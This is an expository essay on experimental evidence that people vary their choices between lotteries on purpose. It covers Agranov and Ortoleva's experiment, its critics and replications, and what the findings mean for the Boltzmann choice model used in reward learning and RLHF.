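# Agranov and Ortoleva's evidence for deliberate randomization, and what it means for Boltzmann models of human choice

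## Three explanations of inconsistent choice, and the Boltzmann model

Stochastic choice is the tendency of a person to choose differently from the same set of options on different occasions. Someone who accepts a gamble on Monday may turn down the identical gamble on Tuesday, or ten minutes later, having learned nothing in between. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee documented the pattern in 1951. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed subjects ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between, and a large fraction of them switched. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, cites an estimate that as many as 30% of respondents may change their answer from one presentation of a pair to the next, which Ryan considers far too many to put down to indifference. (The same label sometimes covers differences between similar people who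 each answer once. That is a separate phenomenon, since nobody in it contradicts themselves.)

This kind of inconsistency makes it harder to infer what people value from what they choose. Economists have offered three explanations: tastes change, people make errors, or people vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) point out in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that predictions and judgments about welfare differ greatly depending on which explanation one adopts. Their own experiment favors the third. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, a 2015 manuscript published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2017, they reported that most subjects varied their answers even when they knew they would get the same question three times in a row. Researchers in economics, psychology and AI use a formula called the Boltzmann model to infer preferences from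 behavior, and they usually interpret it as a model of noise. If people vary their answers on purpose, that interpretation is hard to maintain.

### Lotteries, expected utility and mixtures

Most of the theory concerns lotteries, options that pay stated amounts of money with stated probabilities. Two examples are enough to illustrate every model below. Lottery p pays 0 with probability 10% and 50 otherwise. Lottery q pays 25 with probability 2/3 and 100 otherwise. On average, p pays 45 and q pays 50.

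Some choices between lotteries are trivial. If a lottery were identical to p except that it paid 40 instead of 50, anyone who prefers more money to less would prefer p. Economists call such a lottery dominated (in full, first-order stochastically dominated). Neither p nor q dominates the other, because q always pays something but is much more likely than p to pay less than 50.

Expected utility is the standard theory of how to compare lotteries. A utility function assigns a number to each amount of money, and the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. Utility has no natural unit, so it often helps to convert this value into money. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the person values exactly as much as the lottery.

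Suppose two people are choosing between lotteries p and q. The first badly needs 25 units of money. Under this person's utility function, v1, each unit up to 25 adds 4 to utility and each further unit adds 1, so 25 has utility 100, 50 has 125, and 100 has 175. Lottery p has an expected utility of 0.9 × 125 = 112.5, the same as a sure 37.5. Lottery q has an expected utility of 125, the same as a sure 50, so the first person chooses q.

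The second person's utility, v2, rises by 1 for each unit of money up to 50 and by only 0.25 for each unit beyond that. This reverses the ranking, because for this person p has a certainty equivalent of 45 and q has one of 37.5.

Now suppose that either person could toss a fair coin and take p on heads and q on tails. The result is a mixture, a lottery that gives one option with some probability and another option with the remaining probability. Under expected utility the value of a mixture with share λ of p is

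U(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λU(p) + (1 − λ)U(q).

An average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger of them, so someone who maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers a mixture to both of its ingredients. The person with v1 values the coin toss at 43.75, which is better than p but worse than q. The coin toss would be as good as the better option only if p and q were tied, and then all three would be equally good. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, traces this to the independence axiom, one of the assumptions from which expected utility follows. If people do strictly prefer mixtures, at least one assumption of the standard theory must be false.

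### Changing tastes

Perhaps people want different things at different moments. In the random expected utility model, which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied in 2006, a person draws one of many possible utility functions at random for each choice, then takes the option with the highest expected utility under that function. The probability of choosing option p from a set is therefore the probability of drawing a utility function under which p is the best option in the set.

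Suppose a person's utility is sometimes v1, which leads them to choose q, and sometimes v2, which leads them to choose p. If their utility is v2 62.5% of the time, they choose p 62.5% of the time. None of these choices is a mistake or reflects a wish to vary. The person also never chooses a dominated option, because both utilities increase with money.

The usual explanations for a change in utility are mood, information, company and the wording of the question. Agranov and Ortoleva reasoned that these can easily differ between distant repetitions, which are repeats of a question that come unannounced and with other questions in between. They should hardly differ between repetitions in a row, which are consecutive repeats announced in advance. So Agranov and Ortoleva added the assumption that the utility stays fixed across repetitions in a row. The model then allows inconsistent answers only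 to distant repetitions. A critic could reject this assumption, and Agranov and Ortoleva concede that their data cannot rule out a model in which fresh shocks arise even between consecutive questions that the person knows to be identical.

### Errors

A person might also have perfectly stable tastes and fail to act on them. The drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, describes how this could happen. Each option has a fixed utility, but the person has to work out which is higher from a stream of noisy signals. Call the running total of evidence in favor of p X. It starts at zero, and at each instant it changes by

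α(u(p) − u(q)) + ε.

Here α is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and ε is random noise with a mean of zero, drawn anew each time. The person deliberates until X either rises above a threshold b, in which case they choose p, or falls below −b, in which case they choose q.

If p is better, the total tends to drift upward, but a run of misleading signals can push it to the wrong threshold first. Such errors are more common when the two utilities are close, because the drift is then weak relative to the noise. These close decisions should also take longer. Since the noise is always present, errors can occur on any question, including one with a dominated option.

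For questions repeated in a row, Agranov and Ortoleva again had to add an assumption, this time that people collect no new evidence when they know the question is the same. The argument is that anyone who thought more evidence was worth gathering would have gathered it before answering the first time. If so, the second and third answers should match the first and come faster.

### Deliberate randomization

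In 1985 the economist Mark Machina suggested instead that people may vary their answers on purpose, to get a mixture of the options. Expected utility rules out a strict preference for mixtures, but many other theories of choice under risk allow it. Under those theories, a person can prefer a particular mixture of two lotteries to either lottery and to any other mixture of them. Ryan calls this kind of choice "purposely noisy" and choice in the error models "noisily purposeful".

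But why would anyone want a mixture? One answer is the Cautious Stochastic Choice model, which Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, developed. The person again has a set of utility functions, but this time does not draw one at random. They consider all of them at once, unsure which is the right way to value a lottery, and go by the most pessimistic. In symbols, a lottery p is worth

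V(p) = min over v in W of v⁻¹(E_p(v)),

where W is the set of utilities and v⁻¹(E_p(v)) is the certainty equivalent of p under v. The person then picks whichever option or mixture has the highest V.

Suppose W contains just v1 and v2. Lottery p is worth 37.5 under v1 and more under v2, so its value is the lower figure, 37.5. Lottery q is also worth 37.5, but its lower figure comes from v2. The lotteries have different weaknesses: p may leave the person without the first 25, which matters greatly under v1, while q puts much of its value in a prize of 100, which counts for little under v2. A mixture of p and q reduces both weaknesses.

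| Option | Certainty equivalent under v1 | Certainty equivalent under v2 | Value (the lower one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 37.5 | 45 | 37.5 |
| q | 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Half p, half q | 43.75 | 41.25 | 41.25 |
| 62.5% p, 37.5% q | 42.2 | 42.2 | 42.2 |

A mixture with a share λ of p has a certainty equivalent of 50 − 12.5λ under v1 and 37.5 + 7.5λ under v2. The lower of the two is highest where they meet, at λ = 0.625. Every mixture beats both pure options, and mixtures close to the best one do nearly as well. For example, if an experimenter asks the question three times and pays out one answer at random, choosing p twice and q once is worth about 41.7.

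This is hedging, much as an investor might hold two assets that do badly in different circumstances. The person splits their answers to get the overall distribution of prizes they want, and need not enjoy randomness itself. This motive is just as strong when the repetitions come in a row, so the model allows inconsistent answers in that case, while the amended versions of the other two models do not.

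The frequencies alone can't distinguish this person from the one with changing tastes, though, since both choose p 62.5% of the time. Repeating the question several times in a row can separate them, and so can changing the set of options. For example, a third option r could be a sure payment of 40. A sure 40 has a certainty equivalent of 40 under every utility, so the cautious person prefers r to either lottery alone. Mixing some p into r lowers its value under v1, and mixing in some q lowers it under v2. So the person always chooses r when the options are p and r, or q and r. When all three are available, the mixture of p and q is still best, at 42.2, and the person never chooses r. Removing q from the three options therefore cuts the frequency of p from 62.5% to zero.

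That violates Regularity, the property that removing an option never makes the remaining ones less likely to be chosen. Random utility models always satisfy it. If tastes merely alternated between v1 and v2, removing q would leave p at 62.5%, and r would be chosen the rest of the time. The later version of *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) proves that any model in which people choose the best available mixture must violate Regularity somewhere, unless they randomize only when indifferent.

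The cautious model also ties randomization to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people favor a sure prize more strongly than any single utility function allows. Caution produces this bias because switching to the most pessimistic utility can lower the value of a lottery but not of a sure amount. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed that, with finitely many utilities, a person has a strict desire to randomize if and only if they violate expected utility in this direction. So the model predicts which people should randomize, and this can be tested. It also assumes that people foresee the final distribution of prizes from every possible mixture and pick the best, which its inventors grant may be only partly realistic.

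### The Boltzmann model

Researchers who want to infer preferences from inconsistent choices usually need something simpler: a formula that turns utilities into choice probabilities and can be run backward. The Boltzmann model, also known as logit or noisy rationality, is the usual pick. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, it is the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment. The probability of choosing an option x is proportional to the exponential of its utility times a constant:

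P(x) = exp(β·u(x)) / Σ exp(β·u(c)),

where the sum runs over all the options c in the set. If the options are lotteries, u is their expected utility. The constant β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person chooses the best option more and more reliably. With two options x and y the formula reduces to

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

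Only the utility difference matters. Its size is the strength of preference, and the stronger the preference, the more consistent the choices.

Turning the formula around gives the inference:

u(x) − u(y) = ln(P / (1 − P)) / β.

Under the Boltzmann model, someone who picks x half the time is indifferent. A rate of 75% means odds of three to one, and since ln 3 is about 1.1, the inferred utility difference is 1.1/β. A rate of 90% gives 2.2/β, and 99% gives 4.6/β. An analyst can't identify β from the choices alone, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The analyst has to fix either β or the scale of the utilities, or estimate strength of preference in units of 1/β.

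The Boltzmann formula can be derived from a version of each of the three explanations, so it doesn't settle why people are inconsistent. It follows from the drift diffusion model, where β equals 2αb in continuous time with noise of unit variance, so more caution before answering or clearer signals mean a higher β. It also follows from random utility if the shocks to each option's utility are independent and have a Gumbel distribution. Finally, it follows from a kind of deliberate randomization. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) models people who choose their own probabilities to maximize expected utility minus a term c(P) for each option, which can act as a reward for spreading choices around. With c(P) = P ln P / β, the best probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann ones. But the formula cannot accommodate hedging like that in the example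 with r, because under the formula, removing an option always raises the probability of each of the others.

Still, AI researchers usually interpret the model as describing people who try to pick the best option and sometimes fail. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula for a person who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β. They also show that much of reward learning, the attempt to infer from human behavior what a machine should aim for, can be described this way. The researcher starts with a range of candidate reward functions, which serve as utility, and gives more weight to those under which the person's actual choice was likely. The choice may be a demonstration of a task, a push that corrects a robot's arm, or a decision to switch the robot off.

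Training from human comparisons relies on the two-option form. A person sees two outputs and picks the better one, and developers fit a reward function that makes the recorded picks probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, works this way, and direct preference optimization applies the same idea without a separate reward function. If a person would pick one output over the other three times in four, the fitted gap in reward should be about 1.1/β, regardless of why the person sometimes picks the other output.

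## The 2017 experiment

Agranov and Ortoleva ran their main experiment in January 2013 with 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They compared subjects' choices when questions were repeated far apart with their choices when the same question was repeated several times in a row. The amended models of changing tastes and errors allow no variation in choices when the repetitions are in a row.

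### The questions and the payment

Each lottery had four possible amounts, each with a 25% chance, and a simulated four-sided die determined the outcome. The amounts were in tokens worth 5 cents each. The ten pairs of lotteries fell into three classes. In each FOSD (first-order stochastic dominance) pair, one lottery dominated the other. In the EASY pairs, neither lottery dominated, but one looked clearly better. The HARD pairs had no obvious winner. Agranov and Ortoleva used a pilot experiment to design the EASY and HARD pairs. They wanted EASY questions that most people answered quickly and in the same way, and HARD questions that took people a long time and split them about evenly.

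The last two columns of the table show how many subjects failed to give the same answer all three times.

| Pair | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Gap in expected value | Varied, distant repetitions | Varied, repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSD1 | 98, 98, 98, 98 | 103, 103, 103, 103 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| FOSD2 | 17, 17, 18, 18 | 17, 17, 17, 17 | 0.5 | 6% | not asked |
| FOSD3 | 10, 20, 30, 30 | 70, 100, 120, 190 | 97.5 | 1% | not asked |
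| EASY1 | 23, 23, 30, 30 | 5, 5, 5, 31 | 15 | 3% | 1% |
| EASY2 | 12, 14, 16, 96 | 85, 85, 85, 85 | 50.5 | 1% | 6% |
| EASY3 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 20, 20, 20, 101 | 59.75 | 0% | not asked |
| HARD1 | 38, 38, 38, 77 | 16, 16, 94, 94 | 7.25 | 39% | 48% |
| HARD2 | 10, 10, 90, 90 | 32, 45, 45, 56 | 5.5 | 45% | 45% |
| HARD3 | 6, 84, 105, 200 | 54, 60, 117, 135 | 7.25 | 48% | 33% |
| HARD4 | 13, 30, 51, 81 | 19, 32, 38, 86 | 0 | 51% | 38% |

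Part I had 40 rounds. Each pair of lotteries came up four times, well apart, and subjects weren't told which questions would return. Three of the appearances were identical, and in the other, subjects could also pay one token from their winnings to have the computer flip a fair coin between the two lotteries. Part II was a pair of investment tasks that measured attitudes to risk and gave subjects a break. In Part III, the instructions explained that questions would repeat, and subjects then saw seven of the pairs three times in a row, for 21 rounds. Part IV tested for the Allais paradox, and a questionnaire followed. Subjects learned their winnings only at the end.

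The computer randomly picked one of the 61 rounds in Parts I and III combined and paid only that one. This is essential to the design because, if every round had paid, subjects would have won a collection of prizes, which even someone who maximizes expected utility can have good reason to diversify.

Suppose a subject answers A, A, B in HARD1, where A and B are the two lotteries, and the computer picks one of those three rounds to pay. Each round is equally likely to be picked, so the answers amount to a mixture that plays A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. This mixture pays 38 half the time, and 16, 77 and 94 one time in six each. It gives the subject a chance of 94, which always answering A would not, and a smaller chance of 16 than the 50% that comes with always answering B.

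An expected-utility maximizer who prefers one of the two lotteries, A or B, gains nothing from the repetition and should pick the preferred lottery all three times. Someone who likes mixtures can create one by varying their choices, though three repetitions only allow mixtures in thirds.

### Who varied, and on which questions

With distant repetitions, 90% of subjects varied their answers to at least one question, compared with 71% with repetitions in a row. Both figures include anyone who varied even once, so the table gives a better idea of how common the behavior was. Across the four HARD pairs, an average of 46% of subjects varied their answers with distant repetitions and 41% with repetitions in a row, while almost nobody did on the other pairs.

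Among subjects who varied their choices on HARD pairs in Part III, 70% did so on at least two of the four pairs, or about half of the whole sample. Such repeated variation is hard to explain as an occasional slip.

Agranov and Ortoleva then sorted the subjects by which model could account for their answers. Five (6%) never varied their answers and so fit standard expected utility. Another 18 (23%) varied when the repetitions were far apart but not when they were in a row, and never on a dominated pair, as the amended models of changing tastes and errors predict. The largest group, 49 subjects (61%), varied in both parts but not on dominated pairs. Of the models considered, only deliberate randomization allows this. The remaining eight fit none of the models. Five of them varied on a dominated pair in Part I and on other pairs in Part III, and three varied only in Part III.

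The coin flip gave a more direct test. It was available once for each pair, and 29% of subjects bought it at least once: 24% on a HARD pair, 8% on an EASY pair and 4% on a pair with a dominated option. Random expected utility cannot explain these purchases, even if tastes change from one second to the next. Whatever utility function a person has at the moment of choosing, the coin is at best as good as the better lottery, and it costs a token. Three of the 18 subjects who had seemed to fit either changing tastes or errors bought a coin flip, which rules out changing tastes as the explanation for them. Errors could still explain a purchase, and presumably do for the few subjects who paid to flip a coin between a better lottery and a dominated one. Declining the coin is only weak evidence against deliberate randomization, because anyone who wants to mix can do it for free by varying their answers.

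### What subjects gave as their reasons

The questionnaire asked subjects whether they had chosen different options in Part III and, if so, why. Two research assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study sorted the answers and agreed on 75 of 79. Those 75 included answers from 52 people who had in fact chosen different options. Of these, 41 (79%) wrote that they had done it on purpose, six that they had changed their minds and one that the options were equally good. None called it a mistake. Most of those who did it on purpose mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in how risky the options were. One wrote, "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try."

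These answers are some of the best evidence for deliberate randomization because they don't depend on any model of what happens between repetitions. Their weakness is that the question came at the end, carried no reward for accuracy and asked for a reason, and people are good at supplying reasons after the fact. But the subjects' reports of what they did were accurate. Of the 49 who reported varying their choices, 48 had done so.

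Varying was also linked to the Allais paradox, as the cautious model predicts. About 25% of subjects violated expected utility in Part IV, and these subjects were more likely to vary their answers. The correlation was 0.22 for repetitions in a row (p = 0.045) and 0.19 for distant ones (p = 0.099), which is weak support for the model. Many more people varied than violated expected utility, although the model implies that anyone who strictly prefers a mixture must show the Allais pattern for some prizes. Agranov and Ortoleva answer that the pattern may appear only in some ranges of prizes, and that a couple of questions with small stakes can easily miss it.

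### Three short experiments

The small stakes also raise a concern about the main result, because subjects might have varied their choices out of boredom with so little money on each round. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore gave HARD2 to 26 students at the California Institute of Technology, three times in a row on separate sheets of paper, with prizes ten times as large. The riskier lottery now offered a 50% chance of $45. These students had seen no earlier questions and no coin flip, and they had unusually strong training in mathematics. Half of them (13) still varied their choices, compared with 45% of subjects on the same pair in the main experiment.

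The other two short experiments used no lotteries, and only some participants in each received payment. In one, 47 students at the University of California, Irvine chose three times between $12 today plus $10 in two weeks, and $3 today plus $22 in two weeks, and 34% of them varied their choices. In the other, 57 students chose between $13 each for themselves and two strangers, and a split of $17 for themselves, $27 for one stranger and $1 for the other, and 42% varied their choices. So the behavior isn't limited to gambles, or to people who struggle with probabilities.

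### Does each repetition bring fresh noise?

The conclusion about the 61% depends on tastes and evidence staying fixed while a question is repeated in a row. If each repetition instead brings new shocks to either, a person with no wish to randomize could also answer A, A, B. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that they cannot rule out such shocks.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, the study's main critics, think fresh noise is quite plausible (*Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, 2025). In the usual drift diffusion model, a person starts accumulating evidence anew with each question. If the evidence is internal, such as memories of similar gambles, a person may sample it again even when the question is the same. The critics grant that it is reasonable to assume evidence carries over for someone who consciously gathers information and stops when they have enough.

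Response times offer a partial check. These are the medians, in seconds:

| Repetition | HARD, distant | HARD, in a row | FOSD, in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Second | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 6 | 2 | 1 |

In Part III, subjects thought about a HARD pair the first time they saw it, then answered its repetitions in about two seconds, roughly the time it took to move the mouse to an option and back to the submit button. Agranov and Ortoleva found no statistically significant difference between these later times and those for the dominated pair, where there was nothing left to think about. They take this to support the assumption that people collect no new evidence. It also fits the idea that subjects settled on a plan, such as two safe choices and one risky one, and then carried it out. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, found a similar pattern in mouse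 movements, which became much more direct after the first of three announced repetitions but not across distant repetitions.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues interpret the response times differently. People speed up in almost any laboratory task as they get used to the screen, and here they were also getting used to the lotteries. Every response time includes the time spent reading the options and moving the hand, and familiarity could shorten that part without changing the noisy comparison that produces errors.

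This is possible, but fresh comparisons should still take longer when the options are close, and the median gap in response time between HARD and FOSD pairs fell from four seconds on the first repetition to only one on the second. Reading can explain some of the shrinkage, because a HARD pair has more numbers to take in. Even so, very little time remains for weighing the options again. The speed of the later answers is therefore a reason to doubt the fresh evidence explanation, though it can't exclude a very quick second look. It isn't evidence against fresh tastes, since a change of mood need not take any time. The only evidence against fresh tastes comes from the coin flips and the subjects' own explanations.

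### The effect of announcing the repetitions

The announcement itself may also have changed behavior. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call Part III "convincing evidence of a preference for randomization" when the opportunity is explicit and salient. But they add that asking the same question three times in a row, with a warning, makes it obvious that subjects could vary their answers. Subjects may then vary them because they think the experimenter expects it.

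No subject varied their answers on FOSD1, and some probably would have if they had only wanted to please the experimenters. They might have obliged only where it cost them little. But half of the students also varied their answers in the experiment with larger prizes, where doing so on a whim was more expensive.

Salience is harder to dismiss, because a person who would never otherwise think of mixing might well do so on hearing that the same question is about to come three times. The variation in Part III would then be deliberate, but it would be weak evidence about Part I, or about life outside the laboratory, where repetitions come unannounced. The small drop from 46% to 41% on HARD pairs also doesn't show that nearly all of the variation in Part I was deliberate, because announcing the repetitions may have removed some noise and added some mixing.

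Agranov and Ortoleva connect the two parts by showing that the same people tended to vary in both. Across all seven shared pairs, a subject who varied on a pair in Part III was 35 percentage points more likely to have varied on that pair in Part I. Much of this difference arises because everyone varied more on HARD pairs. Among HARD pairs alone, the difference is 14 points, which is a real but loose connection.

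### The dispute over HARD and EASY pairs

Agranov and Ortoleva also claimed that differences in utility explain little of the inconsistency, whereas error models and the Boltzmann model tie inconsistency to strength of preference. They ran regressions to predict whether a subject would vary on a pair from the pair's label and the difference in expected value or expected utility between its lotteries. When they used expected value, the HARD label raised the probability of varying by 49 percentage points in Part I and 40 in Part III, while the difference in expected value had no significant effect. They concluded that the drift diffusion model fails even without the assumption about repetitions in a row.

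Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that the HARD and EASY labels are proxies for how close the two options are in value. Expected values differ by 0 to 7.25 tokens in the HARD pairs and by 15 to 59.75 in the EASY pairs. The pilot made this likely, because slow answers and an even split are expected when two options are close in utility. A regression that includes both the label and the difference will then attribute the difference's effect to the label. The team reanalyzed the original data from Part I, estimating each subject's utility function from the investment task, and found that inconsistency was high where expected utilities were close and low where they were far apart.

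This is a convincing criticism of the regressions. In several of them, subjects did vary their choices less on HARD pairs with larger utility differences. Agranov and Ortoleva discounted this because the effect lost significance among the 35 subjects who were risk-averse and showed no Allais pattern. But in one specification the estimated effect more than doubled in that group, from −3.37 to −7.73, and lost significance only because its standard error grew almost fivefold. In others it changed sign. The utility estimates were also crude, because 30 of the 78 usable subjects had invested everything and had to count as risk-neutral.

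But closeness can't fully explain the variation either. The lotteries in FOSD1 are only 5 tokens apart, closer than those in three of the HARD pairs, yet nobody varied their choice on it in either part. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that this is a problem for models that add separate noise to the utility of each option. They point out that models in which the noise affects a person's attitude to risk avoid the problem, because a dominated option is worse under any attitude. When Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, used the same pilot method on new lotteries, the EASY and HARD labels did not predict who varied, and differences in expected value did so only in some of their regressions.

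A link between close utilities and inconsistency would not refute deliberate randomization, because the cautious model implies a similar link. Mixing helps a cautious person only when their utility functions rank the lotteries differently, and the functions all give the same ranking when the gap between the lotteries is large enough. In EASY2, for example, a sure 85 is more than twice the average payoff of the other lottery. None of the utility functions in the cautious model is risk-seeking, so all of them rank the 85 first, and the person takes it every time.

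## Replications and later tests

The 2017 results raise the questions of whether people like to mix their choices when they can do so openly, and whether that preference explains ordinary inconsistency, when nobody has told them that a question will be repeated. The answers could differ, since someone might willingly split a bet when offered the chance and still contradict themselves the next day by mistake.

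### Mixing in the open

In a later experiment, which Agranov and Ortoleva summarize in their overview, subjects compared a gamble with a series of sure amounts. For each amount, they could choose the probability of getting the gamble instead of the sure amount. More than three-quarters of subjects mixed over some range of amounts, and the ranges were wide. When the gamble paid $20 or nothing with equal chances, the average subject wanted to mix it with every sure amount from $5.30 to $12.

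The cautious model can't explain this, because in that model mixing a gamble with a sure amount is never better than choosing the better of the two outright. If the sure amount is worth more, adding any of the gamble lowers its value, as in the earlier example with a sure 40. If the gamble is worth more, adding any of the sure amount lowers the gamble's worst certainty equivalent. So these subjects must have had some other motive. They may have been unsure what they wanted, which is how Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prefer to interpret the ranges. The wording also matters. When Yudistira Permana offered a random draw under the label "I am not sure what to choose", subjects took it less than 10% of the time.

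Paul Feldman and John Rehbeck (2022) used a budget task, in which subjects choose from a menu of mixtures. Agranov and Ortoleva report that about 95% of subjects mixed at least once and roughly 45% of all choices were mixtures, even though a verification stage prompted them to reconsider. But this kind of task may itself encourage mixing. Adeney cites a follow-up by Rehbeck and Stelnicki in which the options were just two amounts of money. More than 70% of the mixtures subjects created still gave some probability to the smaller amount.

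Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked in *Stable Randomization* whether mixing is a stable trait. Their 84 subjects made each choice twenty times on a single screen, and one randomly selected choice from the experiment counted for payment. The choices came from four domains: choosing between a risky bet and a sure $15, choosing between a bet and a dominated one, playing a game against opponents whose past behavior was known, and playing a game against other people in the room. 52% of subjects mixed in every domain, and 17% mixed in none.

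Ordinary noise probably doesn't explain this, because subjects could see all twenty answers at once. But the results don't fit the idea that people mix to get a better distribution of prizes either. In one of the dominated problems, a bet paid $25 if a ball numbered 1 to 15 came up and $5 for balls 16 to 20. The other bet reversed the prizes. Always taking the first bet gives a 75% chance of $25, and every switch to the second lowers it. Nearly 70% of subjects still mixed on at least one such problem. Hardly anyone had varied on dominated pairs in 2017, perhaps because dominance was easier to see there. Here, the worse bet paid $25 on some of the balls, and people may have wanted to cover those.

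To find out how much of this was confusion, Agranov and colleagues had subjects make the twenty choices one at a time and told them after each one whether it was the one that counted. This made it harder to think of the choices as a portfolio. Mixing on dominated bets fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40%, and stayed there when the same subjects went back to the original format. Mixing between the risky bet and the sure $15 did not fall. In an online version, instructions strongly hinting that the researchers wanted no mixing made no difference, which weakens the suspicion that subjects mix to please the experimenter. So some people mix by mistake and can learn not to, while others keep mixing where they lose little by it. The cautious model doesn't explain the persistent mixing, since it again involves a sure amount.

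Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Germany's clearinghouse for university admissions requires applicants to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and only one of them, picked at random, counts. Agranov and Ortoleva report that Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) found that 14% of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings even when they had no strategic reason to. The stakes were high, and a change of taste is an unlikely cause because applicants submitted the rankings together. However, the other 86% did not randomize, and some applicants may have misunderstood the rules.

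Many people mix when given an explicit opportunity. How much they mix depends heavily on the format, and they often mix for reasons other than the hedging that the theory describes.

### Two replications of the 2017 design

Adamo and Coricelli repeated the original experiment with the same lotteries and 49 students at the University of Southern California, and tracked their mouse movements. Manghi and colleagues used new lotteries and 109 students in Rome. The last column of the table shows how much more likely subjects were to vary on a HARD pair in one part of the experiment if they had varied on the same pair in the other part.

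| Experiment | Subjects | Varied at least once, distant | Varied at least once, in a row | Link on HARD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 original | 80 | 90% | 71% | 14 points |
| Adamo and Coricelli | 49 | 84% | 65% | 5 points |
| Manghi and colleagues | 109 | 91% | 60% | 14 points |

The main finding holds up well: in both replications, most subjects varied their answers even when they knew that the question would repeat.

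The link between the two kinds of variation is less certain. The case for a common cause depends on a correlation on HARD pairs, and Adamo and Coricelli found no significant one. But their sample was small, and their estimate of 5 points, with a standard error of 8, is compatible with both zero and the original 14. Manghi and colleagues found almost exactly the original link with more than twice as many subjects, so on balance the evidence favors a real but modest link.

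In Rome, 38.4% of subjects varied their answers on the average HARD pair with distant repetitions, and 27.1% did with repetitions in a row. For EASY pairs, the figures were 34.3% and 20.4%. Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of inattention and other noise. But they repeated each pair four times in the distant part and only three times in a row, so subjects had fewer chances to vary in the second case. If each answer were independent, going from four repetitions to three would by itself lower the HARD rate to between 29% and 33%, and the EASY rate to between 26% and 29%. That would explain most of the drop on HARD pairs and about half of it on EASY pairs.

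They also propose that people occasionally "go for the high stake" when one lottery has the better chance of the top prize but is worse in other respects. Their evidence is that answers choosing the high-stake lottery were more likely than other answers to differ from the subject's first answer to the same pair. But this would happen even if people had no such motive. In four of the five pairs whose lotteries differed in the chance of the top prize, subjects mostly chose the lottery with the lower chance. When most people choose that lottery first, most changes from the first answer will be toward the high-stake lottery, whatever causes them.

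Adamo and Coricelli found more errors than Agranov and Ortoleva did in 2017. Twelve of their subjects (24%) changed their choice on a pair in which one option dominated the other when the repetitions were distant, though none did when the repetitions were in a row. The mouse tracking may have contributed, because subjects had to start moving the mouse within half a second of seeing the options. These twelve changed their choices on an average of 3.6 of the seven shared pairs when the repetitions were distant and 1.1 when they were in a row. The other subjects did so on about 2.3 pairs in both parts. Announcing the repetitions seems to have eliminated most of the error-prone group's inconsistency and had little effect on the other subjects.

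In the distant part, these other subjects' mouse paths were no more hesitant when they switched than when they stuck to their first answer. Adamo and Coricelli take this as a sign of deliberate balancing, because they think noisy choices should look more conflicted. The simple drift diffusion model doesn't imply this, since it predicts that errors take just as long as correct choices. A close decision is difficult whichever option the subject picks, so the similar paths are compatible with both noise and deliberate balancing.

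### Do open mixtures match repeated choices?

If people's ordinary inconsistency is a way of getting a mixture they prefer, their repeated choices should resemble the mixtures they pick openly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this with 103 students in Zurich, in a study that *Management Science* accepted in 2025. The experiment used 37 pairs of lotteries, most of them intermediate between the original EASY and HARD pairs. Subjects first chose from each pair four times, with the repetitions far apart and unannounced. Later, they chose one of five urns for each pair. Each urn held four balls, and the number standing for the first lottery ranged from zero to four, so the urns covered every mixture that four repeated choices could produce.

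The two behaviors appear to match well. Subjects were inconsistent in 19% of cases and chose a mixed urn in 25%. On HARD pairs, both figures were about 50%, and on EASY pairs both were 1.5%. Subjects who were inconsistent more often also chose mixed urns more often (a correlation of 0.78).

But the match does not hold in individual cases. Subjects chose a mixed urn 945 times, and their earlier choices had the same proportions in only 144 of these cases, or 15%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore reject the hypothesis that people choose inconsistently to get the mixtures they want. They suggest that having two options close in value makes people both more inconsistent and more willing to leave the decision to chance.

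Is an exact match too much to ask? Someone who wants option A three-quarters of the time, and doesn't know whether the question will return, can't plan to choose it exactly three times out of four. The best they can do is to choose A with a probability of 75% each time. The chance of getting exactly three As is then

4 × 0.75³ × 0.25 ≈ 42%.

For an even mixture, the chance of an exact match is 37.5%. Given the urns that subjects picked, perfect mixers of this kind would have matched about 40% of the time, so the observed match rate should be compared with 40%, not 100%.

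Even so, 15% is far below 40%. If the 945 mixed urns were randomly reassigned among the cases, about 14% would still match, so the exact mixture someone chose is only very weakly related to their earlier proportions. In 61% of the cases with a mixed urn, the subject had given the same answer all four times, whereas perfect mixers would have done so about 25% of the time. For example, subjects put three of the four balls on the lottery with the higher expected value 472 times, and in 334 of those cases they had earlier chosen that lottery every time.

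A defender of deliberate randomization could reply that subjects didn't think of mixing until they saw the urns. That is plausible, but if so, a liking for mixtures can't explain their earlier inconsistency.

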